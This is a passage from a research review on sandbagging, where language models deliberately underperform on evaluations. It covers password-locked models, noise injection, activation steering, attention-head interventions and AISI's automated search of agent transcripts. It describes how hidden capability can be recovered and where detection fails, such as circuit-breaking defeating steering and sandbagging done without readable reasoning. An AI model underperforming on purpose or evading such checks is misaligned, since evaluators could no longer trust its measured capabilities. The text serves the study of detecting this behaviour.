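This method is also a search, but over versions of the model instead of outputs. It reports the best result from many noisy runs and the run with no noise, so the ratio can never fall below 1, and chance alone will usually push it somewhat higher. A ratio above 1 is therefore evidence of deliberate underperformance only if it is higher than chance would explain.

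Noise mostly failed on later password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues measured an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they weren't. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that noise failed on all eleven of their password-locked models. Tice and colleagues had warned that their results, all on multiple-choice questions or similar short answers, might not extend to sandbagging that arises in training.

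Le and colleagues change the activations more selectively. They find the direction along which activations differ between honest and sandbagging answers, then set the activations to their honest value along that direction at a few layers. This recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, which supports the idea that a decision about whether to try is shared across subjects. But the method needs a few examples of the model performing honestly, and evaluators may not have any they can trust. It also failed on models whose developers had used *circuit-breaking*, a technique that disrupts the activations again at every step.

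Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They recorded which heads were active together when a model answered honestly and when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. In all four models, groups of heads that normally worked together became less connected during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections raised accuracy during sandbagging more than switching off random heads did. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models answered honestly.

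They then trained small adjustments to these heads on a few correct answers. These are some of the results for a password-locked version of Mistral on multiple-choice questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise injection | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 17.8% |
| Adjusting the selected heads | 51.6% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 50.3% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 51.4% |

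The adjusted heads did far better than fine-tuning, but hardly better than the two prompting methods, which need no access to the model's internals. On another password-locked version, both prompting methods outperformed the adjusted heads. Fine-tuning's weak result is less surprising given that Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations for multiple-choice questions, the only kind Niyigaba and colleagues tested. Niyigaba and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that the change in connections causes the sandbagging.

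### Artificial sandbaggers and real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers built or instructed to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why an ability could be harder to recover from a model that hides it on its own. Such a model's underperformance could depend on its situation in complicated ways, whereas a password lock may be a simple switch. Their locked models had also practiced the hidden ability in training, which may have made it easier to recover. Finally, a model that underperforms on its own might never produce the partial successes that reinforcement learning needs.

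They tested one of these worries, that recovery is easy only because the lock is added at the end of training, with tiny models that applied sequences of simple functions. Models that had the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that acquired it later. The number was still small, so the late addition of the lock is not the only reason recovery is easy. But this was a toy task, and Le and colleagues found that instructions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produce sandbagging along a different internal direction, so a method that works on one kind may fail on another.

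Real sandbagging could also be easier to catch. Taylor and colleagues' models had learned when to underperform and didn't need to reason about it, but a model that decided for itself might have to reason in text that evaluators can read. It might also represent what it was doing more clearly in its activations, which would make it easier for probes to detect. The auditing games can't settle this because they covered only ten models over two games, with one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final game were versions of Llama-3.3-70B.

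Evaluators also have no password to unlock a real model. Taylor and colleagues knew how well each model performed when unlocked, so they could tell that the recovery was complete. If evaluators train a real model and its score doesn't change, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the training failed to bring it out.

AISI has also searched for sandbagging in its own tests, by having Claude Sonnet 4 read 2,700 records of AI agents' test runs from between January and March 2025. Claude flagged 12 as possible sandbagging, but human reviewers found that all 12 were false alarms. The same setup had caught 84% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it did as well on the real records, the 3/n rule puts the rate of sandbagging in such runs below about 0.13%. However, the models in the artificial examples had instructions to leave notes about their strategy, so this limit applies only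 to sandbagging that is just as open.
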